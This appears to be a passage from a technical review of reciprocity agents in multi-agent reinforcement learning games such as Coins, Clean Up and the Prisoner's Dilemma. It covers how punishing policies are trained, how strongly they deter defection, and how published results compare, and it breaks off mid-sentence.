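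Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, measured how learners divided the apples and the work in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Eating an apple earns a reward of 1 and cleaning earns nothing. One type of learner received its own reward plus a weighted average of the other players' recent rewards, which is close to training on the sum of all players' rewards. A group of five such learners produced 1,530 apples, the most of any group. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. A group of learners trained to avoid inequality shared both apples and cleaning almost equally, but produced about 12% fewer apples.

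Morri and colleagues saw the same pattern with two players. They used a smaller version of Clean Up to test QMIX, an established algorithm that trains separate agents on their total reward. QMIX achieved a high total reward, with a large gap between the two players' rewards.

An amTFT agent that learned such a division would enforce it. If its cooperative policies left all the cleaning to the partner, a partner that stopped to eat an apple would gain by departing from them, and the debit would rise. The punishment might not work, though. Theorem 1 requires the partner to earn more under cooperation than under mutual punishment, and that condition fails if the partner earns nothing under either.

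Stastny and colleagues generalise amTFT so that its cooperative policies maximise whichever welfare function the designer chooses. A welfare function is a formula that turns the players' payoffs into one score. In their game where one option gives the players 4 and 1 and the other gives them 2 each, the players could also choose by tossing a shared coin, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

| Welfare function | Payoffs 4 and 1 | Payoffs 2 and 2 | Coin toss |
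|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian (lower payoff) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Nash (product) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Each function favours a different outcome, and agents trained on different functions often fail to cooperate with each other. In their experiments, Stastny and colleagues used the sum of the players' rewards, with and without a penalty for inequality. All these functions count only the players' payoffs, so harm to outsiders has no effect on training.

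Morri and colleagues' agent never sees its partner's reward, so it can't add that reward to its own. It predicts how the partner will reply to each of its actions, then uses its own Q function to estimate what the resulting situation would be worth to it in the partner's place. It adds a weighted version of this estimate to its own expected return. Cooperation then means doing what the agent would want if the positions were reversed. Two such agents reached the best total in three matrix games, even when the players' payoffs differed. In the smaller Clean Up, they reached the highest total and divided it almost equally. The method requires both players to have the same actions and the same kind of stake in the game.

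### Weights on the partner's reward

Wang and colleagues vary the training objective between selfish and joint by giving each learner its own reward plus w times its partner's. Setting w = 0 makes the learner purely selfish, and w = 1 trains it on the sum of both rewards. For the single controller, they use a weighted sum of the two players' rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂.

The researchers tested the controller in Apple-Pear, a game with one apple and one pear. One player gets a reward of 1 for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, and the other player's rewards are the reverse. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01. The researchers kept each player's weight between 0.1 and 0.9 because weights of 0 and 1 produced what they call a meaningless policy. A player with a weight of 0 learns to avoid fruit because nothing it collects adds to the total. Its partner, training beside an idle player, also learns a worse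 policy.

The cooperative policies are trained with both players' weights set to 0.5, so each player collects the fruit it prefers. A defecting policy for the apple-lover is trained with the apple-lover's weight set to 0.75 and the pear-lover's to 0.25. The pear then adds 0.375 to the weighted total if the apple-lover takes it but only 0.25 if the pear-lover does, so the total is higher when the apple-lover takes both fruits.

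Wang and colleagues used separate learners instead of the controller in Fruit Gathering, their version of the Gathering game, where an apple is worth 1 to whoever eats it. With the controller's weights of 0.6 and 0.4, every apple would add more to the total if the first player ate it, and the researchers expected that joint training might let that player take them all. They trained the defecting policy with w = 0 and the cooperative one with w = 0.5, so "cooperative" in this game means valuing a partner's apple at half of one's own.

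Mixing the two trained policies produces intermediate degrees of cooperation. A mixture with weight 0.6 averages the two policies' action probabilities, with 60% of the weight on the cooperative policy and 40% on the defecting one. In both games, total reward rose as the two players' mixtures became more cooperative. The weights only rank policies, so a policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

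Their reciprocity agent uses these mixtures instead of switching suddenly between policies. A second network estimates how cooperative the partner is, and the agent responds with a mixture slightly more cooperative than that estimate. The researchers trained this network on recordings of the two original policies, labelled 1 and 0, so here too cooperation means resembling a particular trained policy. In Fruit Gathering, the main clue was how often the partner fired its beam, so the network could rate a partner as cooperative even if it took most of the apples simply by being faster.

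### One objective, several behaviours

Choosing an objective doesn't determine which behaviour training will produce. For example, the runs that Stastny and colleagues discarded settled on the equal split, although the other option has the higher total.

If each player has its own learner, the two can settle on the option with the lower total. The total is 5 if both pick the first option, 4 if both pick the second, and 0 if they differ. Suppose one player picks the first option with probability q. The expected total is then 5q if the other player picks the first option and 4(1 − q) if it picks the second, so the first is better only when q is above 4/9. Two learners that start by choosing at random, with q = 1/2, are just above this threshold, and random variation early in training can push them below it. Each then does better by moving further towards the second option. Once both have settled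 there, a player that switches alone reduces the total from 4 to 0. A single controller could switch both players at once and collect 5.

Not every failure has this explanation. QMIX missed the highest total payoff in all three of Morri and colleagues' matrix games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with totals of 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 if one player defects and 2 if both do. In that game, cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does, so there was no suboptimal local optimum where the learners could get stuck.

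In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues found a subtler gap when they made apples worth a reward of 2 to two of the five players and 1 to the rest. Giving more apples to those two would have raised the total reward. None of the learners did this, even those that received the other players' true rewards, and the two ate about as many apples as everyone else.

Stastny and colleagues could recognise the unwanted runs because the best total is easy to work out in a game with two options. In a game like Clean Up, where the best total can't be read off a payoff table, a researcher who sees a stable and productive division of labour may be unable to tell that training stopped short of a better one. The agent will still punish partners who depart from the division it learned.

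## How the punishing policy is trained

A punishing policy can harm the partner only through moves that the game allows, so some systems add a fine to the game. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) adds one to Coins that lets an agent reduce its partner's reward by up to 1.1, losing the same amount itself. The maximum fine is slightly more than the 1 that a player gains by taking a coin. A designer can set the size of a fine directly, but in a reciprocity agent the designer sets only the training objective, and the penalty is whatever harm the trained network does.

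### A game with sabotage

A small game shows how the objectives differ. Two players each choose to cooperate (C), defect (D) or sabotage (S) at the same time. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| Own choice | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D | Other player chooses S |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| S | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The game is symmetric, so the other player's payoff comes from the same table with the choices swapped. If one player sabotages and the other defects, the saboteur gets −1 and the defector gets 0. Without sabotage, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other player does, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating or sabotaging, so a player who cares only about its own payoff never sabotages.

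### Selfish self-play

The punishing policies in amTFT and CCC come from selfish self-play, in which each learner receives only its own reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe this as the standard way to train agents for zero-sum games. They ran it for 40,000 games in Fishery and 100,000 in Coins, and they reused Pong agents that had trained for 38,000 games.

In a zero-sum game, a selfish policy is also as hostile as possible, because every point it gains is a point the other player loses. In a social dilemma, a selfish policy harms the other player as a by-product of pursuing its own reward. A selfish agent in Fishery catches the young fish on its side because they are worth 1 to it, and its partner suffers because fewer fish swim across and mature. Selfish training gives an agent no reason to learn a move that hurts its partner without benefiting itself, so a selfish punisher in the three-action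 game plays D. If the partner also defects, both get 2.

### Minimising the partner's reward

Stastny and colleagues replaced the selfish punisher with a hostile one in their version of amTFT. The hostile punisher is trained to minimise the partner's reward, so its own reward has no effect on what it learns. Clifton and Riché had already trained a punishing network on this signal, −R₂, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft. In the three-action game, such a punisher plays S against a defecting partner, which gives the partner 0 instead of 2 and the punisher −1 instead of 2.

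The two objectives also lead to different play in Coins. Suppose the partner takes every coin the agent leaves. For a selfish punisher, reaching a coin of its own colour first is worth 3 points, because it gains 1 instead of losing 2, while reaching one of the partner's coins first is worth only 1. For a hostile punisher, taking the partner's coin leaves the partner 3 points worse off, because the partner loses 2 instead of gaining 1, while taking a coin of the agent's own colour leaves the partner only 1 point worse off. If a coin of each colour is equally far away, the selfish punisher should go for its own and the hostile one for its partner's.

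The most harmful action is sometimes to wait. Stastny and colleagues designed a variant of Coins in which some coins pay out only if both players step on them together, and others can be collected only by the player of the matching colour. A selfish punisher would collect its own coin, but an agent can punish by waiting instead, which prevents any coin from being picked up. With perfect punishment, both players get 0.

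### The minimax value

A designer who trains a policy to minimise its partner's reward must also specify how the partner plays during training, because the reward depends on both players. Suppose a designer trains two hostile punishers against each other in the three-action game, and both learn to sabotage, so each gets −1. A self-interested partner would respond to sabotage by defecting and get 0, so the −1 overstates how much the punisher can hurt such a partner.

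The punisher therefore needs a training partner that maximises R₂. The punisher receives −R₂ and the partner receives R₂, so the training game is zero-sum even though the original game is not. Solving it gives the partner's minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the punisher can hold a partner that responds as well as possible:

v₂ = min over π₁ of [ max over π₂ of V₂(π₁, π₂) ]

Here π₁ is the punisher's policy, π₂ is the partner's, and V₂ is the partner's value. In the three-action game, the partner's best reply earns 4 against C, 2 against D and 0 against S (sabotage). The minimax value is the lowest of these, 0 per round, which the punisher achieves by playing S.

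The formula has the punisher choose first and the partner reply. In matching pennies, this order matters if the players cannot randomise, because the player who replies sees the other's coin and always wins. If the players can toss their coins, each wins half the time in either order. This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for two-player zero-sum games. Under the theorem, the order of the minimum and the maximum makes no difference once players can randomise.

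According to the folk theorem, as *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) summarises it, sufficiently patient players can use punishment to sustain any pair of actions that gives each of them more than their minimax value. The punishment is the action that minimises the other player's best possible payoff. An agent that punishes with a selfish policy may leave its partner with a payoff well above the minimax value, as in the three-action game, where the partner gets 2.

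Players can also end up below their minimax values if both punish at once. Stastny and colleagues consider two agents that maximise different welfare functions and switch permanently to their minimax actions after a deviation. They prove that, under certain conditions, each agent's return from some point on is no higher than its minimax value. In the three-action game, both agents would sabotage and each would get −1 a round.

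A minimax punisher guards against its partner's best possible reply, so it may do less harm to a weak partner than it could. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each move a third of the time and holds every partner to an average payoff of 0, including one that always plays rock. A hostile punisher trained against that partner would learn to play paper, lowering the partner's average to −1. But if the partner then switched to scissors, it would win every round until the punisher adapted.

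Clifton and Riché's agents learn during play, so they may have to start punishing before they know how. The version that Clifton and Riché analyse mathematically divides time into blocks. After a defection, the agent spends the first part of the next block learning to punish and the rest applying what it has learned. The length of the punishment therefore depends on how much data the agent needs to learn a good punishing policy and how long that policy takes to bring the partner's average reward close to its long-run level. Unlike in amTFT, it does not depend on how much the partner gained by defecting.

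### Retaliation in Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, adapted an existing algorithm, minimax-Q, to learn the retaliation. Michael Littman introduced minimax-Q in 1994 for players who need to defend themselves in zero-sum games. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it replaces the usual assumption that the learner will get its best outcome in the next state with a more cautious estimate:

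V(s) = max over π of [ min over b of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, b) ]

The learner picks probabilities π(a) for its actions, and the opponent then picks the action b that is worst for the learner. Jacq and colleagues instead treat the defector as the player defending itself, and train the other agents to make the defector's best outcome as bad as possible.

With two players, each Foolproof agent learns five Q functions: one for cooperation and, for each player, one for the value of defecting against cooperators and one for the value of facing retaliation. The retaliating policy comes from its own Q function, so the agent can switch between cooperating and retaliating without relearning either.

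The published update for the retaliation takes the maximum, over the defector's actions, of the minimum over the punishers' policies. Read literally, this makes the defector commit to one action before the punishers respond. In rock-paper-scissors, the defector would then get −1, because the punishers could always play the winning move. But Jacq and colleagues treat retaliation and cooperation in that game as having the same value, 0, and their trained agents punished by playing at random, which gives an average of 0. Both facts fit the ordinary minimax value, in which the punishers choose their probabilities first. The order makes no difference in the three-action game, where either version gives 0 and the retaliation is S.

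The agent repeats the retaliation K times, where K is the following ratio, rounded up:

(V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r)

V_d is the defector's payoff from defecting, V_c its payoff from cooperating and V_r its payoff under retaliation. Each repetition of the retaliation lasts a whole game, or one round in a matrix game. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, V_d, V_c and V_r are 0, −1 and −2, so one repetition is enough in theory. In practice, they found that adding a second made the agents much more robust against selfish learners.

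The researchers also tested a three-player game in which selfish play and punishment involve different actions. The players receive a cake, and each chooses to share, rob or poison it. If all three share, each gets 1/3. If one robs while the others share, the robber gets 1/2. If the other two rob, a player's best choice is to rob as well, which yields 1/6 on average. If the other two poison, robbing yields −1/2 and the player can get at most 0. A pair of selfish punishers would therefore rob, while a pair that minimised the third player's best payoff would poison. When a standard Q-learning agent played with two Foolproof agents, it learned to share.

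This method requires more information than training on a hostile objective alone. The agents must observe each other's actions and rewards, and they must tell each other when they are exploring so that none of them punishes exploration as defection. The game must also be symmetric.

### The opponent model in Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), which Morri and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a partly hostile punisher without access to the partner's rewards. It first predicts how the partner will act, using a three-part opponent model.

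The first part, the encoder, is a recurrent network. After each turn, it combines the state of the game and both players' actions with its memory of earlier turns. The second part converts this memory into a probability distribution and draws from it a short list of numbers that summarises how the partner is currently playing. The third part, the conjecture, takes the state, this summary and one of the agent's possible actions, and gives a probability for each action the partner might take in response.

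The three parts train together on stretches of consecutive turns from stored games. The training objective rewards the model for giving a high probability to the action the partner took and penalises abrupt changes in the summary between turns. The agent can repeat the prediction for each of its own possible actions and compare the results.

### Two Q functions from one

The agent learns an ordinary Q function from its own rewards. Q₁(s, x, y) is its expected return in state s if it plays x and its partner plays y. Let â₂ be the response that the conjecture predicts to the agent's action a₁. RQA then defines a cooperative Q function and a defecting one:

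Q_C(s, a₁, a₂) = Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) + λ_C Q₁(s, â₂, a₁)

Q_D(s, a₁, a₂) = Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) − λ_D Q₁(s, â₂, a₁)

The last term estimates the partner's return by reversing the players' roles. The agent adds it when learning to cooperate and subtracts it when learning to punish. The designer sets the weights λ_C and λ_D separately. At λ_D = 0 the punishing policy is selfish, and as λ_D grows, its own return matters less.

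In the three-action game, suppose that the agent predicts its partner will play D and that its action now does not affect later rounds. Defecting scores 2 − 2λ_D, because each player would get 2. Sabotage scores −1, because the agent would get −1 and the partner 0. The two scores are equal at λ_D = 1.5, because switching from D to S lowers the agent's payoff by 3 and the partner's by 2. Above that weight, the agent sabotages. If the agent predicted C instead, defecting would score 4 and sabotage 1 + λ_D, so the cut-off would be 3. An agent with a weight between 1.5 and 3 therefore sabotages if its opponent model predicts D but defects if it predicts C.

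The choice of training partner matters here too. In one of their two set-ups, Morri and colleagues train the punisher in self-play, against another agent with the same objective. With a weight of 2 in the three-action game, two such punishers would not both settle on sabotage, because defecting against a saboteur scores 2 and sabotaging scores only 1. One could settle on sabotage and the other on defection, or both could choose randomly between the two, playing each half the time. A partner that always defected would get an average of 1 a round against a punisher that chose randomly, compared with 0 against one that always sabotaged.

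Using the agent's own Q function in place of the partner's can also make the agent keep punishing a partner it can't harm. Suppose the partner had some protection and still got 2 when the agent sabotaged it. The agent would still estimate that the partner got 0, because the agent itself would get 0 in the same position. A punisher with a weight above 1.5 would go on sabotaging, giving up 3 points a round without lowering the partner's payoff.

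Morri and colleagues added these formulas to an existing algorithm, multi-agent soft actor-critic, in which one set of networks estimates returns and another chooses actions. The formulas change only how the second set learns, and the updates for cooperation and punishment differ by a single sign.

### Counting shortfalls

RQA's switching rule keeps a running total, G, of how much worse the partner has treated the agent than a cooperator would have. After each turn, the shortfall δ is the value the agent would have expected from a cooperative partner minus the value it gets from the partner's actual action. The rule then updates the total:

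G ← max(0, G + δ)

The agent uses its own cooperative policy to model the cooperative partner. Both values in the shortfall come from Q_C, but the role-reversed term depends only on the agent's own action, so it cancels out and the shortfall measures only the agent's own loss.

If both cooperative policies in the three-action game play C, the shortfall is 3 − 0 = 3 when a partner defects and 3 − (−1) = 4 when it sabotages. amTFT counts the partner's gain, so its debits would be 1 for defection and −2 for sabotage, and it would ignore a saboteur that RQA would punish.

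G never falls below zero, so a partner cannot build up credit through good behaviour to offset a later defection. Once G passes a threshold, the agent follows its punishing policy for K steps, resets G to zero and returns to cooperation. It does not count shortfalls during the punishment. The designer sets K in advance, unlike the punishment length in amTFT, so a weaker punishing policy would run for as many steps as a stronger one.

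### Results in matrix games

Morri and colleagues tested the method in three repeated matrix games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In Stag Hunt, hunting together pays 4 each, but if one player hunts while the other forages, the forager gets 3 and the hunter gets −1. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2, although their combined payoff is highest when both name 10.

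The partner was a selfish agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. It learned to exploit an RQA agent that always cooperated. The PPO agent averaged 3.7 to the RQA agent's 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 8.5 to 4.9 in the Traveler's Dilemma.

The researchers then added the switching rule in two ways. In the frozen version, they trained the cooperative and punishing policies in self-play beforehand and kept them fixed while the PPO agent learned. In the learning version, the RQA agent trained both policies while playing against the PPO agent. The table shows the two players' total reward at the end of training.

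| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO agents | PPO and frozen RQA | PPO and learning RQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the first two games, both versions brought a selfish learner to almost complete cooperation. The learning version's result is more surprising, since the agent started training without a cooperative policy to return to or a punishing policy to deter its partner. Its gain in the Traveler's Dilemma is less certain because the ranges overlap: the total of 16.8 has a reported spread of 2.9, and the 14 for two PPO agents has a spread of 4.

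### Where the recipes give the same punishment

The Prisoner's Dilemma results don't show whether the hostile term contributed anything. With Morri and colleagues' payoffs, defecting instead of cooperating raises the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. A selfish punisher, a hostile punisher, an RQA punisher with any weight, and a Foolproof agent computing the minimax value (which is 1) therefore all defect. The same is true in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection always raises the defector's payoff and lowers the other player's.

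| Punisher | Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Choice against D in the three-action game | Punisher's payoff, partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (amTFT, CCC) | D | D | 2, 2 |
| Hostile (Stastny and colleagues) | D | S | −1, 0 |
| RQA, weight below 1.5 | D | D | 2, 2 |
| RQA, weight above 1.5 | D | S | −1, 0 |
| Minimax (Foolproof Cooperative Learning) | D | S | −1, 0 |

The last column gives the payoffs in the three-action game.

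In the other two matrix games, the recipes can produce different behavior, but only against some partners. In Stag Hunt, a selfish punisher facing a hunter does best by hunting too, which doesn't punish the hunter. An RQA punisher forages instead once its weight exceeds 0.2. In the Traveler's Dilemma, an RQA punisher facing a partner that names 10 should name 9 if its weight is below 1, and 2 if it is above 1. Against a partner that names 2, punishers trained with any of the recipes name 2.

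## Punishing policies too weak to deter

In the three-action game, a partner that defects against a cooperating agent gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. A selfish punisher responds by defecting, which lowers the partner's payoff from 3 to 2 each turn. A hostile punisher sabotages, which lowers it from 3 to 0. Defecting is still worthwhile if the partner's total loss from punishment, discounted to the moment it defected, is less than 1.

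### How much punishment is enough

Punishment starts one turn after the defection, so a partner with discount factor δ multiplies its loss on the first turn of punishment by δ, its loss on the second by δ², and so on. At δ = 0.9, the partner loses 0.9 from one turn of selfish punishment, which is less than it gained by defecting. It loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 from two turns, which is enough to deter it. One turn of hostile punishment is enough, because the partner loses 2.7.

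More generally, if defecting gains the partner g and each turn of punishment costs it ℓ, then k turns are enough when

ℓ(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) > g

Each extra turn adds less than the one before, and even endless punishment costs the partner only ℓδ/(1 − δ). A sufficient length therefore exists only if

δ > g/(g + ℓ)

This limit is 1/2 for the selfish punisher, the same value the amTFT theorem requires in this game, and 1/4 for the hostile punisher. At δ = 0.5, a partner facing the selfish punisher loses 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, and these losses never total more than the 1 it gained.

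| Partner's discount factor | Turns a selfish punisher needs | Turns a hostile punisher needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.52 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | No length is enough | 1 |
| 0.3 | No length is enough | 2 |
| 0.25 | No length is enough | No length is enough |

Making a mild punishment longer only slightly widens the range of partners it deters. Two turns of selfish punishment deter partners with a discount factor above about 0.62, and endless selfish punishment lowers that threshold only to 0.5. A single turn of sabotage lowers it to 1/3.

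### Selfish play that suits the partner

Selfish self-play is meant to find two policies that are best responses to each other, but both players can do quite well under such a pair. If mutual defection in the three-action game gave each player 2.8 instead of 2, selfish players would still defect, but each turn of punishment would lower the partner's payoff by only 0.2. At δ = 0.9, the agent would have to punish for eight turns instead of two to deter defection. At δ = 0.83, no number of turns would be enough.

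The trained policies in the Pong Player's Dilemma have a similar problem. Against a cooperator, a selfish policy earns 14 points more than a cooperative one (13 compared with −1). But two selfish policies each earn only 6 points less than two cooperative ones (−7 compared with −1). If we assume, as a rough approximation, that points accumulate at a steady rate, a partner that defects for the whole game does worse than a cooperator only if it is punished for more than 70% of the game. In Coins, exploiting a cooperator earns 41 points more than mutual cooperation, and mutual selfishness earns 66 points less, so the figure is 38%.

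Punishment can even raise the punished player's payoff. In a game from Stastny and colleagues, one equilibrium gives the first player 4 and the second player 1, and another gives each player 2. If the cooperative policies choose the first equilibrium and selfish training settles on the second, switching to the selfish policies to punish the second player would double that player's payoff.

A hostile punisher could do only slightly better. If it picked the first option at random with probability 2/3, it would hold the second player to an average of 2/3, compared with 1 under cooperation. No policy can push that player below 2/3, its minimax value. The second player gains nothing by deviating alone in this game, so it needs no deterrent. But in a game with more opportunities to gain by deviating, no punisher could do much to deter a player whose share of the cooperative total is barely above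 its minimax value.

### Punishers that play badly

A punisher may also fail to do what its training objective rewards. Suppose the selfish punisher in the three-action game mistakenly cooperates on 30% of its turns. A defecting partner then averages 2.6 during punishment and loses 0.4 a turn. At δ = 0.9, the punishment has to last four turns instead of two to deter defection. If the partner's discount factor is below about 0.71, punishment of any length fails to deter it. If the punisher cooperates half the time, the partner averages 3 and loses nothing.

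An amTFT agent can partly compensate for a weak punishing policy by punishing for longer, provided its simulated partner plays as well as the real one. An RQA agent cannot do this because its punishment length is fixed.

A punisher can be weaker than its self-play score suggests. Garrido-Merchán works through a zero-sum game with two states and a discount factor of 0.9, in which both players follow fixed policies. From the starting state, the first player's return is 6.71, although the best possible opponent would hold it to 4.74. If the second player were a punisher, it would leave its target almost 2 points better off than necessary. The target could also nearly double its return, to 13.29, by switching to its best response against the same opponent. A designer who took 6.71 as the payoff under punishment would therefore badly overestimate the threat.

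Some evidence of clumsy punishment comes from the smaller Clean Up game that Morri and colleagues used, where agents can zap each other only within two cells. During training against a PPO partner, the switching RQA agent attempted about 60,000 zaps and landed about 12,000, or one in five. Two RQA agents that always followed their cooperative policies attempted far fewer zaps and landed about three in ten. These totals include early training, when an agent is still learning to aim, so the final policy may have been more accurate.

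The effect on the PPO partner was small. The partner cleaned 189 units of dirt, compared with 160 when it played an RQA agent that always cooperated, and it collected 80 apples instead of 100. Both differences are in the direction punishment should produce, but well within the variation between runs.

### Partners that care little about the future

An amTFT agent has to assume a discount factor to calculate its partner's loss. If it assumes 0.9 in the three-action game, it stops after two turns of selfish punishment. A partner with a discount factor of 0.6 values that loss at 0.96, so it still has a net gain of 0.04.

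A trained partner's discount factor is a number in the training code. Garrido-Merchán points out that an experimenter who finds defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has measured the game's threshold of 1/2 and learned nothing about the training algorithm.

In games where a turn is a single step across a board, the partner has to be much more patient for punishment to deter it. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe a version of their Coins tournament with games of 1,000 turns, in which two cooperators averaged 69 points each and two selfish agents averaged 2. A partner punished with selfish play therefore loses about 0.067 points a turn, while stealing a coin gains it about 1 point. With these averages, the formula gives a minimum discount factor of roughly 0.94. A partner with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep stealing however long the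 agent punished it. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their own Coins agents with a discount factor of 0.98.

Later turns can also matter less because the game's payoffs shrink, even if the partner is perfectly patient. In an example from Lerer and Peysakhovich, the gains from cooperation halve every turn, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on the first three turns. Defecting against a cooperator gives one and a half times the current amount, and mutual defection gives nothing. A player that defects on the first turn gains 0.5. One turn of punishment only cancels that gain, so deterring the player takes two turns, over which it loses 0.75. If defecting gave twice the current amount, the player would gain 1, and even endless punishment would only cancel it.

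### When cooperation resumes

When an agent returns to cooperation after each punishment, a partner can exploit a slightly inadequate punishment repeatedly. Suppose the selfish punisher in the three-action game acts for only one turn and δ = 0.9. Steady cooperation is worth 30 to the partner, and defecting once before cooperating forever is worth 30.1. A partner that defects again whenever cooperation resumes receives 4 and 2 alternately, which is worth 30.53, so its gain over steady cooperation rises from 0.1 to 0.53.

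Two turns of punishment would make this cycle unprofitable for the partner, but a partner that defected anyway would still hurt the agent. The agent would receive 0, 2 and 2 in each cycle, an average of 1.33 per turn, compared with 2 if it always defected. In amTFT, a larger severity factor α makes this happen less often, because punishments last longer and the agent returns to cooperation fewer times.

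The 1,000-turn version of the Coins tournament roughly shows how much a defector gains when amTFT returns to cooperation. It included a version of amTFT with an infinite α, so its first punishment never ended. A selfish partner averaged 2 points against another selfish agent, 8 against the agent with infinite α, and 33 against an amTFT agent with α = 4. About 6 of the 33 points therefore came from what the partner took before the first punishment began, and about 25 from the agent's later returns to cooperation.

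### SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC

Lerer and Peysakhovich use three measures to compare agents in their tournaments. S₁(X, Y) is the average total reward of an agent of type X paired with a partner of type Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the partner's average. C stands for a player that always follows its trained cooperative policy, and D for one that always follows its selfish policy.

SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)

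Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

SelfMatch measures how well two agents of the same type do together. Safety is the agent's reward when facing a defector minus what it would have earned by defecting too, so a large negative number means defectors can exploit it. IncentC measures deterrence as the amount a partner gains by cooperating with the agent instead of defecting, and it should be positive.

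The tournament matched policies from separate training runs. Its average payoffs in Coins give these values:

| Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT makes cooperation the better choice. A partner earns 65 by cooperating with it and 32 by defecting. The same defecting policy earns 109 against a pure cooperator and 2 against another defector, so amTFT removes most of the profit from exploitation but punishes less harshly than constant defection.

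Grim punishes more harshly but doesn't deter defection, because it also punishes partners who cooperate. Its partner earns −56 by cooperating and 3 by defecting.

IncentC compares only two of the partner's possible policies, so even a positive value doesn't mean that cooperation is the partner's best response. For example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.6, tit-for-tat would have an IncentC of 1, yet its partner does best by alternating between defection and cooperation.

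### Conflicting figures for Pong

The results for the Pong Player's Dilemma are less clear because Lerer and Peysakhovich's main results table and appendix disagree. The table gives amTFT a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5. In the appendix, an amTFT agent averages −11 against a selfish partner and two selfish agents average −7, which implies a Safety of −4. A partner averages −4 against amTFT whether it cooperates or defects, which implies an IncentC of 0.

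Rounding can't explain the gap. The appendix gives whole numbers, so each difference could be off by at most 1. Safety would then be between −5 and −3 and IncentC between −1 and 1, but both figures in the main table fall outside these ranges.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested amTFT again with the same 18 pairs of trained Pong agents and found a Safety of −5.2 and an IncentC of 2.6. The Safety score is closer to the one in the appendix, while the IncentC score is closer to the one in the main table. Pure cooperators and defectors also scored slightly differently than in the earlier tournament, so the results aren't exactly comparable. An IncentC of 2.6 is still small in a game where a defector can take 14 extra points from a pure cooperator. Coins provides much stronger evidence that amTFT can deter defection.

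If the appendix is right, weak punishment is only part of the problem in Pong. A defector scores −4 against amTFT, 3 points better than against an opponent that is always selfish. A cooperator also scores −4, 3 points worse than with another cooperator, probably because amTFT sometimes punishes it by mistake. Without the cooperator's loss, IncentC would be 3.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also compared amTFT with CCC in a riskier version of Pong. When a player scores, the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is still 2 points. They kept the trained policies and changed only the scoring.

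| Agent and game | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT, ordinary scoring | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| CCC, ordinary scoring | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| amTFT, risky scoring | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| CCC, risky scoring | −12.2 | −5.7 |

CCC deterred defection slightly better than amTFT under ordinary scoring, but under risky scoring its partner did better by defecting. CCC responds only to its own rewards, and a defector can score many times before a large loss occurs. In a game of 1,000 turns, that delay leaves too little time for punishment to outweigh the defector's gains. The punishing network was the same in both games, so its strength alone doesn't determine whether an agent deters its partner.

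### Retraining the partner

A more demanding test is to fix the amTFT agent's policies and switching rule, then train a partner against it to maximise the partner's own reward. The partner can discover ways of cheating that the tournament didn't include. When Lerer and Peysakhovich ran this test in Coins, the selfish partners learned to cooperate.

This result supports the tournament's finding that cooperating with amTFT earns more reward than defecting. It doesn't rule out a way of cheating that earns more than cooperating, because the learner may have missed it. The other Coins policies take only the current board as input. If the learner does too, it can't count how many coins it has stolen or how long a punishment has lasted, so it would struggle to find a plan such as stealing until just before the agent responds.

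The PPO learners that cooperated with Morri and colleagues' switching agent in matrix games passed a similar test, but defection is easy to deter in these games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 and then loses 2 on each turn of mutual defection, so some punishment length is enough for any discount factor above 1/3. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by undercutting a partner that names 10 and loses 8 on each turn in which both name 2, so the discount factor only has to be above 1/9. In Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by abandoning a partner that hunts. A punishing policy could succeed in all three games and still be too weak for a game in which the partner loses little on each turn of punishment.

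Lerer and Peysakhovich could not get the retraining test to work in Pong. Several features of the game would have made it difficult:

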